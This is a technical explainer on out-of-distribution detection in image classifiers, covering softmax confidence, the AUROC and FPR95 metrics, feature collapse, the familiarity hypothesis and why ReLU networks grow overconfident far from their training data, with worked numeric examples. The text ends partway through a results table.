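# Out-of-distribution detection: how neural networks treat unfamiliar inputs as familiar ones

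## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when a trained machine-learning model receives an input unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for detection with a neural network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and is then given a photograph of an airplane. The network can only output "cat" or "dog", so it returns one of them, and it may do so with high confidence if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. Software that relies on the network might then receive "dog, 95%", with no indication that the image shows neither animal.

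### From picture to probability

A classifier of this kind works in three steps. Most of the network turns the pixels into features, the numbers that it computes in its last hidden layer. A final layer combines the features into one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

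The class with the largest $p_k$ becomes the answer, and that largest probability is the softmax confidence.

Suppose the airplane produces a logit of 4 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". The confidence in "dog" is then $e^4/(e^4+e^1)$, or about 0.95. Logits of −1 and −4 give the same confidence, because only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 5 instead of 3 raises it to 0.993. Softmax divides all of the probability among the listed classes, and "neither" is not one of them. An input that scores poorly on both classes can therefore get the same confidence as one that scores well on both.

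### Which inputs are out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. Because these definitions depend on an input's source rather than its appearance, an OOD input can look identical to an ID one. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) studies rain gauges clogged with dust and debris. A blocked gauge reads zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so a single reading from it is indistinguishable from one taken by a working gauge on a dry day.

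*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a standard benchmark, gives a stricter definition that excludes such overlaps. Under this definition, a distribution is OOD only if some region of inputs and labels holds nearly all of its probability and almost none of the training distribution's. Photographs of cars meet this condition for a classifier of animals. According to the paper, earlier work, including the founding papers, offered no formal definition. Rarity alone does not make an input OOD. A hairless cat may be unusual among the training photographs and still come from the same distribution as the rest.

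Inputs can differ from the training data in two main ways. Semantic shift introduces classes or meanings absent from training, such as an airplane shown to a classifier trained on cats and dogs. Covariate shift changes how inputs look or how they were collected but not their correct labels, as with a blurred dog, a cartoon cat or a scan from another hospital's machine. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report that most of the field tries to detect only semantic shift, on the grounds that a good classifier should cope with a blurred dog. Zhang and colleagues follow this convention and count the blurred dog as in-distribution. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for medical imaging and game-playing agents, where designers may want the system to refuse whenever conditions differ from training in any way. The same photograph can therefore be out-of-distribution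 under the general definition and in-distribution in a benchmark, so a published detection result means little unless the reader knows which convention it uses.

Researchers also grade OOD inputs by distance, from near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, to far-OOD inputs, which hardly resemble it at all. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) gives the usual example of a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects. For this network, pictures from CIFAR-10, a sister collection with ten other classes such as "frog" and "truck", are near-OOD, and photographs of house numbers are far-OOD.

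Papers define near-OOD inputs in different ways. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes them as semantically or visually closer to the known classes. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses the probability that a group of classifiers will confuse the OOD inputs with known classes. Zhang and colleagues sort OOD inputs by image content when the training set is CIFAR. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much that closeness of meaning becomes hard to judge, so there they sort by how badly existing detectors perform, which makes near-OOD inputs harder to detect by definition.

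Three older tasks overlap with OOD detection, and their names often stand in for it.

- Anomaly detection looks for any departure from one notion of "normal", such as a scratched part on an assembly line, without sorting the normal items into classes.
- Novelty detection looks for items that belong to none of the training categories, usually as material for further learning and not as faults.
- Open-set recognition requires a classifier to name the known classes correctly and to reject everything else.

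For a classifier, open-set recognition and OOD detection are nearly the same task, and Yang and colleagues say they differ mostly in how they are tested. Open-set researchers hold back some classes of one dataset, while OOD researchers bring in other datasets. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead reserve "open-set" for new classes within the same domain. The distinction may not last. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, searched the leading venues for papers that use models linking images and text. Up to April 2025, they found more than twenty on OOD detection and one on open-set recognition, which they treat as absorbed into the hard cases of OOD detection.

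### A score, a threshold and two ways to grade them

A detector computes a single number for each input, called the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. If the score is softmax confidence, the detector accepts inputs whose confidence is above the threshold and flags the rest as OOD. Engineers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which requires no OOD examples.

A small example shows how researchers grade such a detector. Suppose five photographs of cats and dogs receive confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and five pictures of other things receive 0.96, 0.80, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55.

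AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input, so it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The five ID and five OOD pictures form 25 ID-OOD pairs. In 21 of them, the OOD picture has the lower confidence, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

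FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID pictures, the detector must accept all five to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.70. Two of the five OOD pictures score above it, at 0.96 and 0.80, so FPR95 is 40%.

A few bad cases can affect FPR95 much more than AUROC. If a badly lit photograph scoring 0.58 replaces the one at 0.70, AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.76. But the threshold has to drop to 0.58 to keep accepting every ID picture. At that threshold, four of the five OOD pictures are also accepted, so FPR95 doubles to 80%. Real experiments show a similar gap. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 against cropped pictures from Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small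 photographs. Plain softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.953 but still accepted 34.7% of the OOD pictures when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ID pictures.

The same name can also refer to two different measures, depending on which class is treated as "positive". Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so they set the threshold where the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and measure the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags. On the original ten pictures, the same scores give 40% under the first definition and 60% under the second. AUROC is the same under either choice.

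Neither number measures what share of alarms will be genuine. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that AUROC is not ideal when one class greatly outnumbers the other, and OOD inputs may well be rare in deployment. If ten of 10,000 pictures are OOD, a detector that misses 34.7% of OOD inputs would catch six or seven of them. It would also flag 5% of the 9,990 familiar pictures, producing about 500 false alarms.

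AUROC makes different tasks comparable, and the scores show that near inputs are harder to detect than far ones. As of 2021, when Fort and colleagues wrote, the best published detectors reached about 0.99 at telling CIFAR-100 images from house numbers (far) but only about 0.85 at telling them from CIFAR-10 images (near). Fort and colleagues also tried the CIFAR task by eye and estimated their own AUROC at 0.96, in a version that was easier for people because they had to remember only the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They do not present this as the limit of human performance, but it suggests that some of the difficulty lies in the images and not only in the detectors.

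### From outliers to neural networks

Statisticians worked on this problem long before neural networks became common. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that departs markedly from the rest of its sample. The survey points out that this definition leaves open how to measure the departure and how large it must be to count as "markedly". In out-of-distribution detection, the score measures the departure and the threshold sets how large it must be.

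One-class methods learn what a single normal class looks like and treat whatever falls outside it as abnormal. If every training example has the same correct output, a flexible network can satisfy its training objective by giving that output to every input. According to Salehi and colleagues, this happens to Deep SVDD, a 2018 method that learns to place normal data close together. After long enough training, it maps all inputs, normal and abnormal, to one point.

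Classifiers posed another form of the problem because they have several known classes and still need a way to decline an input. Early work on abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the case to someone else, used simple models such as support vector machines. Open-set recognition gained a formal objective in 2012, which Zhang and colleagues restate as the share of accepted inputs that are actually OOD. In 2016, OpenMax used extreme value statistics to adjust a deep network's class scores for unknown inputs.

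The deep-learning literature on OOD detection mostly descends from Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper of the same year. They tested whether the softmax confidence that every classifier already computes could reveal errors and OOD inputs in images, text and speech. The confidences were poor when read as probabilities. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But it usually gave real digits an even higher confidence, so ranking by confidence still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The method did much worse when the shift was small. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, and from blogs, whose style is closer to newswire, with an AUROC of 0.61. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, when the paper was published at a conference, and by 2023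 Zhang and colleagues wrote of hundreds of papers.

### Noticing, predicting errors and coping

Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished between detecting inputs from another distribution and detecting inputs the classifier will get wrong. Much later work conflates these two tasks, often along with a third, classifying inputs correctly despite the shift in distribution. The cat-dog classifier shows how the three differ.

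| Input | Answer returned | Unfamiliar? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | "dog" | No | Yes |
| Blurred photograph of a dog | "dog" | Yes (covariate shift) | No |
| Blurred photograph of a dog | "cat" | Yes (covariate shift) | Yes |
| Airplane | "dog" | Yes (semantic shift) | Yes, and no right answer is available |

Suppose a classifier trained on clear photos of cats and dogs labels an ordinary cat "dog", labels one blurred dog correctly and another "cat", and is also shown an airplane. A detector of unfamiliar inputs in the broad sense should flag both blurred dogs and the airplane, but not the ordinary cat. An error predictor should flag the ordinary cat, because its label is wrong, and ignore the blurred dog that was labeled correctly. Lu and colleagues list two established fields that predict errors on familiar data: misclassification detection, which looks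 for wrong answers, and selective classification, in which the model abstains when its confidence is too low. Robustness, the ability to answer correctly despite a shift in the data, would correct the label of the second blurred dog but could not help with the airplane, which belongs to neither class.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that research on OOD detection typically aims to catch a classifier's mistakes but tests something else. The usual test labels each input by its source, so it counts a detector as correct for accepting an in-distribution image even when the classifier gets that image wrong. They also consider the name "near-OOD" misleading because the tests leave out covariate shifts, which are even closer to the training data and cause many errors. They propose measuring the error rate on the inputs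 a system accepts, averaged over all thresholds. When they used this measure to compare methods from the separate fields across many kinds of shift, plain softmax confidence did best overall.

The objection is strong when the purpose is to avoid wrong answers. It is weaker when a correct answer would not be good enough. A hospital may not want a diagnosis from a type of scan that nobody has validated, even if the network is right, and in that case the source of the input is what matters. Jaeger and colleagues themselves accept source labels for problems such as anomaly detection, where there is no classifier whose errors could be counted.

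Detecting a change in the input can also conflict with classifying it correctly despite the change. A detector that reacts to any change in appearance will reject blurred pictures of dogs that a robust classifier would have labeled correctly. Zhang and colleagues test for this by mixing covariate-shifted pictures into the ID test set and requiring detectors to reject only new classes. This was a significant challenge for every approach they tried.

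## How features learned for known classes represent an unfamiliar input

A classifier learns features only to tell the known classes apart. It represents an unfamiliar object as a combination of these features, so the "nearest" class is the one whose features are most similar. How similar the objects look to a person doesn't directly affect the result.

### What training keeps

In older outlier detection, a person chose the features. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) gives the example of a famous table of iris measurements. If the training data contain only the species versicolor and virginica, flowers of a third species, setosa, are obvious outliers because their petals are much shorter. The comparison works because someone measured the petals of every flower. A neural network instead learns its own features, and training favors the ones that help with the known classes.

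The formula for that signal shows why. Let $h_j$ be the value of feature $j$, and let $w_{kj}$ be the weight that the final layer gives this feature in the logit of class $k$. The logit is then $z_k = \sum_j w_{kj} h_j$, plus a constant. Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss $L$ that is small when the correct class gets a high probability. For each training image, the adjustment to feature $j$ depends on the derivative

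$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = \sum_{k} (p_k - y_k)\, w_{kj}$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The differences $p_k - y_k$ always add up to zero. If a feature has the same weight for every known class, the whole sum is zero, and the image does nothing to strengthen or refine that feature. Some unneeded features survive anyway, because they are left over from the random starting weights or because they help with some other distinction. The loss of such features is a tendency, not a law.

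Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 with 95% accuracy. Fur or a face might be enough to distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs have both. When they plotted the network's features for pictures of dogs along the two directions of greatest variation, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. A detector that measured distance from the known classes in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs, barely better than guessing. A person would also judge a dog to be closer to a cat than to a truck, but would still see that it was not a cat.

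Because three classes and a small network are an extreme case, Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given labeled examples of both ID and OOD features, which no real detector would have. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder OOD collections from ImageNet. They count its remaining error as irreducible, and it still exceeded 5% in the largest model they tested, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is a little strong, since a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find.

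Even where the features differ, detection depends on using the ones that matter. When Li and colleagues measured distance only along the directions that worked best for a given OOD collection, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others. This suggests that some useful information survives training, but that the ID data alone are not enough to identify which directions contain it.

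### When different inputs receive the same features

The dogs are an example of feature collapse, in which a network gives different inputs the same or nearly the same features. If two inputs have identical features, they also have identical logits, softmax confidence and distances to every class, so no score computed from the features can separate them.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a result of this kind for training on a single domain, meaning one kind of data, such as chest X-rays. The proof divides an input into domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, and assumes that the two are independent. It then takes an idealized training objective for the learned features $h$ and the label $y$:

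$$\mathcal{L} = I(x_d x_y; h) - \beta\, I(h; y)$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount of information one quantity provides about another. The first term penalizes information about the input, the second rewards information about the label, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Every training image comes from the same domain, so information about the domain increases the objective without helping to predict the label. Features that minimize the objective while keeping everything relevant to the label must have $I(x_d; h) = 0$, which means they contain no information about the domain features. A network that reached this minimum on chest X-rays would have no feature indicating whether an image was an X-ray. Real training may not reach this minimum, but *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a particularly severe loss of independent feature directions in networks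 trained on single domains.

In a related effect called neural collapse, the features of each class converge on that class's average late in training, the averages spread out evenly, and the final layer's weights line up with them. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that CenterLoss, an extra training term that pulls each class into a tighter cluster, made OOD detection worse. Tighter clusters leave more empty space in which an unfamiliar input could stand out, but nothing in the training forces unfamiliar inputs into that space.

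The wider evidence on neural collapse is unsettled. A 2022 study by Haas and colleagues tested L2 normalization, which rescales every feature vector to the same length. Two later papers describe its results differently. According to *Don't Collapse Your Features*, normalization brought on neural collapse early and improved detection. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace*, features close to neural collapse made detection harder, and normalization partly offset this effect.

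*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) derives a case in which neural collapse would make detection easy. Under neural collapse and weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, the features of OOD classes shrink towards zero and the network's average output becomes evenly spread over the known classes. This result depends on the paper's definition of OOD, under which a class is OOD exactly when the network's average output for it is evenly spread in this way. Dogs that receive the features of cats would therefore not count as OOD.

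### The familiarity hypothesis

Detectors built on classifier features still beat chance on many tasks. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis explains this by proposing that these detectors mainly detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of novel ones. Many features are positive when some pattern is in the image and zero when it isn't. The logit for "cat" adds up the features that usually accompany cats. A lizard activates fewer of them, so its largest logit is low, and a detector can use that low value to flag the image. If no feature responds to scales, the lizard's scales don't contribute to the detection.

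Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features exceeded a threshold for each image. With the threshold at 1, images of the known classes activated about 10 features on average, and images of the four novel classes about 6. The gap held at every threshold except the lowest. Other researchers had already reported that novel objects produce feature vectors of smaller magnitude. But in *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point to an earlier method, PostMax, that relies on unknown images having feature vectors of larger magnitude, and they see no consistent pattern in either direction.

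Unfamiliar backgrounds could also lower the count, so Dietterich and Guyer ran a second experiment to find which features depended on the object itself. They trained a classifier on eight classes from PASCAL VOC, an image collection with each object outlined, and added training pictures from ImageNet. The known classes included birds, boats and dogs, and the seven novel ones included cats, cars and sofas. They then heavily blurred the object in copies of the known-class images and left the background sharp. They called a feature a presence feature if its activation fell in the blurred copy and an absence feature if its activation rose.

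The final layer can weight either kind for or against a class, which gives four groups. The table covers the novel image that the detector rated as most novel, and shows how much each group lowered its largest logit compared with an average image of the predicted class.

| Feature group | When a known object is blurred | Role in the class's logit | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Activation falls | Counts for the class | 6.23 |
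| Negative absence | Activation rises | Counts against the class | 1.11 |
| Negative presence | Activation falls | Counts against the class | 0.13 |
| Positive absence | Activation rises | Counts for the class | 0.05 |

About 83% of the drop across these four groups came from positive presence features, which normally respond to the object and support the class. These features also accounted for nearly all of the variation in the novelty score across all 857 novel images. The four groups leave out features that blurring barely changes, so they don't fully account for the logit, but detection accuracy closely tracked the loss of positive presence features. In the novel images with the lowest novelty scores, these features contributed more to the logit than they did in an average known image.

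The hypothesis also predicts that training on additional classes should help, because the network then learns more specific features whose absence can indicate a novel input. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as novel. They trained one network on the ten known classes and another on those plus the remaining 80. For both networks, the detector used only the logits of the ten known classes. Adding the 80 classes raised the detector's AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Many features also became more specialized. With ten training classes, every feature was active on at least 20% of the known images, while with 90 classes a few were active on 2% or less.

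Richer features should also help a detector of novelty, so this improvement does not by itself favor the hypothesis. Two other results fit the hypothesis better. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones after the extra training. A detector that measured distance in feature space reached an AUROC of only 0.588, although it should have improved if novel objects now had distinctive features.

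Dietterich and Guyer suspect that the limitation comes from learning features on data that lack the novel classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens surrounded by only vertical or only horizontal stripes. The cats were later virtually blind to lines in the other orientation. The comparison illustrates the idea but isn't evidence about neural networks.

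### Errors that follow from missing features

If a detector flags inputs that show too few familiar features, it should also flag known objects whose features are hidden. For example, a fence in front of a dog lowers the largest logit. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the blurred PASCAL pictures, treating blur as an extreme form of occlusion. The detector separated sharp known objects from sharp novel ones with an AUROC of 0.671. When they blurred only the known objects, AUROC fell to 0.540, which removed most of the detector's already small advantage over chance.

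The opposite error occurs when a picture contains both a familiar object and a novel one. Suppose an unknown animal stands beside a parked car. The car activates the usual car features and produces a high logit for "car". The detector uses only the largest logit, which the animal can't lower except by covering part of the car. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each on its own, which requires an object finder that will draw a box around something it has no class for.

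They also predict that an attacker could hide a novel object by changing the pixels slightly to raise the logit of any one known class.

### The familiarity trap

A novel object can escape detection because it has most of the same features as a familiar one, even if the two don't share a picture. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) call classifiers' tendency to mistake a new category for a similar known one with high confidence the "familiarity trap". They measured it with photographs of wild species, using the biological family tree to grade similarity. They trained one network on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, both from scratch, because a network pre-trained on other pictures might already have learned about the "new" species.

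Unfamiliar species in the same genus as a known species were the hardest to detect. Using the largest logit as the detection score gave an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. Detection generally improved with distance on the family tree, but it got worse for the most distant group, plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, so the networks may have learned features that respond to them. If so, a fern could be closer to the known birds in feature space than a snail is, even though snails are much more closely related to birds.

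When a new class resembles the known ones, a network's existing features make the class easier to learn but harder to reject as unfamiliar, as when a network trained on many warblers is given a new one. More detailed labels help with detection. Lang and colleagues found that networks trained to name species detected novel birds better than networks trained only on broader groups. This agrees with the auxiliary-class result, since finer distinctions require more specific features.

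Lang and colleagues also penalized features that identified broader groups such as genus and family, hoping to leave features specific to each species. AUROC for detecting the nearest species rose from 0.680 to 0.699 in birds and from 0.753 to 0.766 in insects, but detection of more distant species got worse. The reason for the improvement is uncertain, because training that instead encouraged features of the broader groups also raised AUROC, to 0.693 in birds and the same 0.766 in insects.

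### Looking for what the score leaves out

Dietterich and Guyer propose, but do not build, a possible way around the problem: a separate, general detector of "interesting image content". If the detector marked a region that activated few learned features, that region might contain a novel object.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, built a detector on a similar principle. They used a B-cos network, a design whose whole computation for a given image reduces to a single linear map. The weights of that map, $\theta(x)$, can be compared directly with the image $x$:

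$$\text{novelty}(x) = 1 - \cos(\theta(x), x)$$

The better the weights line up with the image, the more of its content the network has accounted for, and the lower the novelty score. Sivaprasad and Fritz add this score to an ordinary familiarity score, the distance to the two nearest training examples in feature space. In one of their examples, rockets are the normal class and airplanes are anomalies. The airplanes lie close to the rockets in feature space, so distance alone misses some of them, and the combined score detects more.

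They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies, but they used the test labels to pick the best threshold for each class. Accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91 with dogs as the normal class and wolves as the anomaly, but stayed at 0.83 with trucks and pickup trucks. To detect differences in meaning like these, Sivaprasad and Fritz compute the novelty score from a late layer instead of the pixels. The method can find content that the last step fails to explain, but not content that earlier layers have discarded.

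Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute part of the loss of information about unfamiliar inputs to the final layer. Under their attenuation hypothesis, the classifier learns small weights $w_{kj}$ for features that aren't needed to recognize a class. These weights help it identify known classes, but they also suppress unexpected activity that could reveal an unknown object. In one ImageNet class, 40 known images had an average logit of 8.96, and the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to the class averaged 8.14. The unweighted features of the two groups were visibly different.

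Their detector, COSTARR, therefore uses the features both before and after weighting. It takes the class $m$ with the largest logit and joins the feature vector $h$ to the weighted vector $h \odot w_m$, in which each feature is multiplied by its weight for that class. It then compares the joined vector $v_m$ with $\mu_m$, the average of such vectors over correctly classified training images of the class:

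$$S(x) = \lambda_m(x) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \cos(v_m(x), \mu_m)\bigr)$$

The factor $\lambda_m$ is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A high score requires both a large logit and a typical pattern of features, including features not normally used for that class. In the example above, the average scores were 0.647 for known images and 0.369 for unknown ones, a much wider gap than the one between the logits.

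COSTARR outperformed the other methods in the main tests, which covered five networks, but the evidence for its explanation is less consistent. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested reduced versions of the method against NINCO, a set of images chosen to avoid ImageNet's classes. They scored each version on both rejecting unknown images and classifying known ones correctly.

| Score used | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
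|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.625 | 0.706 |
| Similarity of weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| Similarity of unweighted features only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.812 |

On ResNet-50, an older design, the unweighted features made a large difference, as the hypothesis predicts. On Hiera-H, a newer design, weighted features alone did almost as well as the full method. Most of the gain on Hiera-H seems to come from comparing an image with the average for its class, not from recovering suppressed features. COSTARR is also limited to the features the network has learned. It can recover a feature that the weights for "cat" suppress, but in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the dogs' features were almost the same as the cats' even before weighting.

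## What softmax confidence does as inputs move away from the training data

As the cat-dog example showed, softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between the logits. In a classifier with three classes, logits of (10, 5, 5) give the first class a probability of

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+e^{5}+e^{5}} = \frac{1}{1+2e^{-5}} \approx 0.987$$

Softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.987 for logits of (10, 5, 5) and also for logits of (2, −3, −3). Subtracting 8 from every logit multiplies every term in the fraction by $e^{-8}$, which cancels. If familiar images of that class usually score about 10, a score of 2 suggests that most of the usual features are missing, but the probability is the same.

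Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the confidence. Halving (10, 5, 5) lowers it to 0.86, and dividing by ten lowers it to 0.45, not far above the 0.33 of an even split. Doubling the logits raises it to 0.9999. The confidence on an unfamiliar input therefore depends on whether the gaps between its logits are larger or smaller than usual. A theorem shows that the gaps grow without limit for some inputs, but most experiments on ordinary unfamiliar images find that they shrink.

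### Why a ReLU network becomes certain far from its data

Many image classifiers use the ReLU function, $\max(0, t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any input, some of the network's units are on, with positive outputs, and the rest are off, with outputs of zero. While that pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so its logits are an affine function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + c$. If a change in the input switches some units on or off, $V$ and $c$ can change. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own affine function.

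Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this structure to prove that confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $a$. The scaled inputs $ax$ lie along a straight ray. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves it can't come back, and there are only finitely many regions. Beyond some value of $a$, the ray must stay in one region forever. In that region, the logit of class $k$ is

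$$f_k(ax) = a\,(v_k \cdot x) + c_k$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for that class. Let $m$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over every other class eventually grows in proportion to $a$, and its probability is

$$p_m(ax) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k \neq m} e^{-a\,(v_m - v_k)\cdot x \,+\, c_k - c_m}}$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks towards zero, so the probability tends to 1.

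With two classes and a lead of $0.5a$, the confidence is 0.62 at $a=1$, 0.88 at $a=4$ and 0.993 at $a=10$. It rises because the network extends a straight line far beyond the data that determined its slope, not because the input at $a=10$ gives any better evidence for the class than the input at $a=1$.

The theorem doesn't cover directions in which two classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$, but these make up a negligible share of all directions. The proof also fails in a region where two classes have identical rows in $V$, which Hein and colleagues find hard to imagine in a normally trained network. The theorem applies to convolutional and residual networks as well as simple ones.

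Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect. If the constant is 10, the two-class example reaches 0.993 at $a=100$ instead of $a=10$. Hein and colleagues conclude that methods that work on the classifier's output cannot identify such inputs. This is true of the probabilities, but the gaps between the logits grow without limit, so a check for abnormally large logits would catch the extreme cases.

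Radial-basis networks behave in the opposite way. Such a network compares the input with each training example $x_i$ and adds up contributions that fade with distance:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_{ki}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}$$

Far from all the training examples, every contribution is close to zero. The logits are then almost equal, and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability near $1/K$. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training example, and let $B$ be the largest value of $\sum_i |\beta_{ki} - \beta_{ji}|$ for any two classes $k$ and $j$. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if

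$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{B}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$$

For two classes with $\gamma = 1$ and $B = 10$, both probabilities lie between 0.49 and 0.51 once the nearest example is 2.5 units away.

High confidence far from the data is therefore a property of a type of network, not of classification or softmax. Hein and colleagues left open the problem of getting a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proposed adding an extra class to a ReLU network. Far from the data, the probability of this class provably dominates those of the original classes.

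### Confident answers within the range of real images

If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, an image can't be scaled up indefinitely, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit matters by taking images of random noise and finding the smallest multiplier at which the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers.

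They then moved the scaled pixels back into the valid range. In all four networks, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. With a multiplier of 8.1, about 88% of evenly distributed pixel values exceed the maximum, so the resulting image is mostly saturated. It is still a valid input, and limiting the pixel values did not prevent near-certain answers. Hein and colleagues propose extra training on noise, which made such high-confidence images much rarer in most of the networks.

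Researchers had known for several years that such images existed. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for them with an evolutionary algorithm that altered images at random and kept the highest-confidence image found so far for each class. On a digit classifier, it took fewer than 50 rounds to produce static-like images that the network labeled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

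High confidence was harder to produce on ImageNet. After 20,000 rounds of changing individual pixels, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes had an image above 99%. Nguyen and colleagues had more success with an algorithm that drew regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes. The median confidence for its images reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. People couldn't recognize most of the objects, but in many of the images they could recognize a fragment once they knew the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the confidence slightly, which suggests that the network had been adding up local features and that their arrangement had little effect.

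Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to how classifiers learn. A classifier only has to draw boundaries between classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be much larger than the area that the training images occupy. An image can lie deep inside the "baseball" region and be nothing like a baseball. Different networks share some of these regions. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, about 64% of the images evolved for one received the same label from the other. Only 6% had a confidence above 99% in both, which means much of the extreme confidence was specific to one network.

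Retraining with an added class for fooling images helped on ImageNet but not on digits. After each of fifteen rounds of retraining, the search still found new images that fooled the digit classifier. On ImageNet, a single round lowered the network's median confidence on newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that networks can tell the artificial patterns from photographs more easily than from digits.

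The networks in this experiment are old. Because the search selected for high confidence, its results show that these images exist, but not how often high confidence occurs without such a search. Classifiers do better on the unfamiliar images that people actually collect.

### Confidence is still informative on average

Hendrycks and Gimpel found the same useful ranking with photographs as with digits and noise. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, none of which belonged to its ten classes, but it was usually more confident on familiar images, so the AUROC was 0.95. Confidence also separated the classifier's right answers on CIFAR-10 from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, although the wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%.

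Measurements by Hein and colleagues show both the general pattern and its limits. The table gives their results for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network.

| Images | Average confidence | AUROC against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | – |
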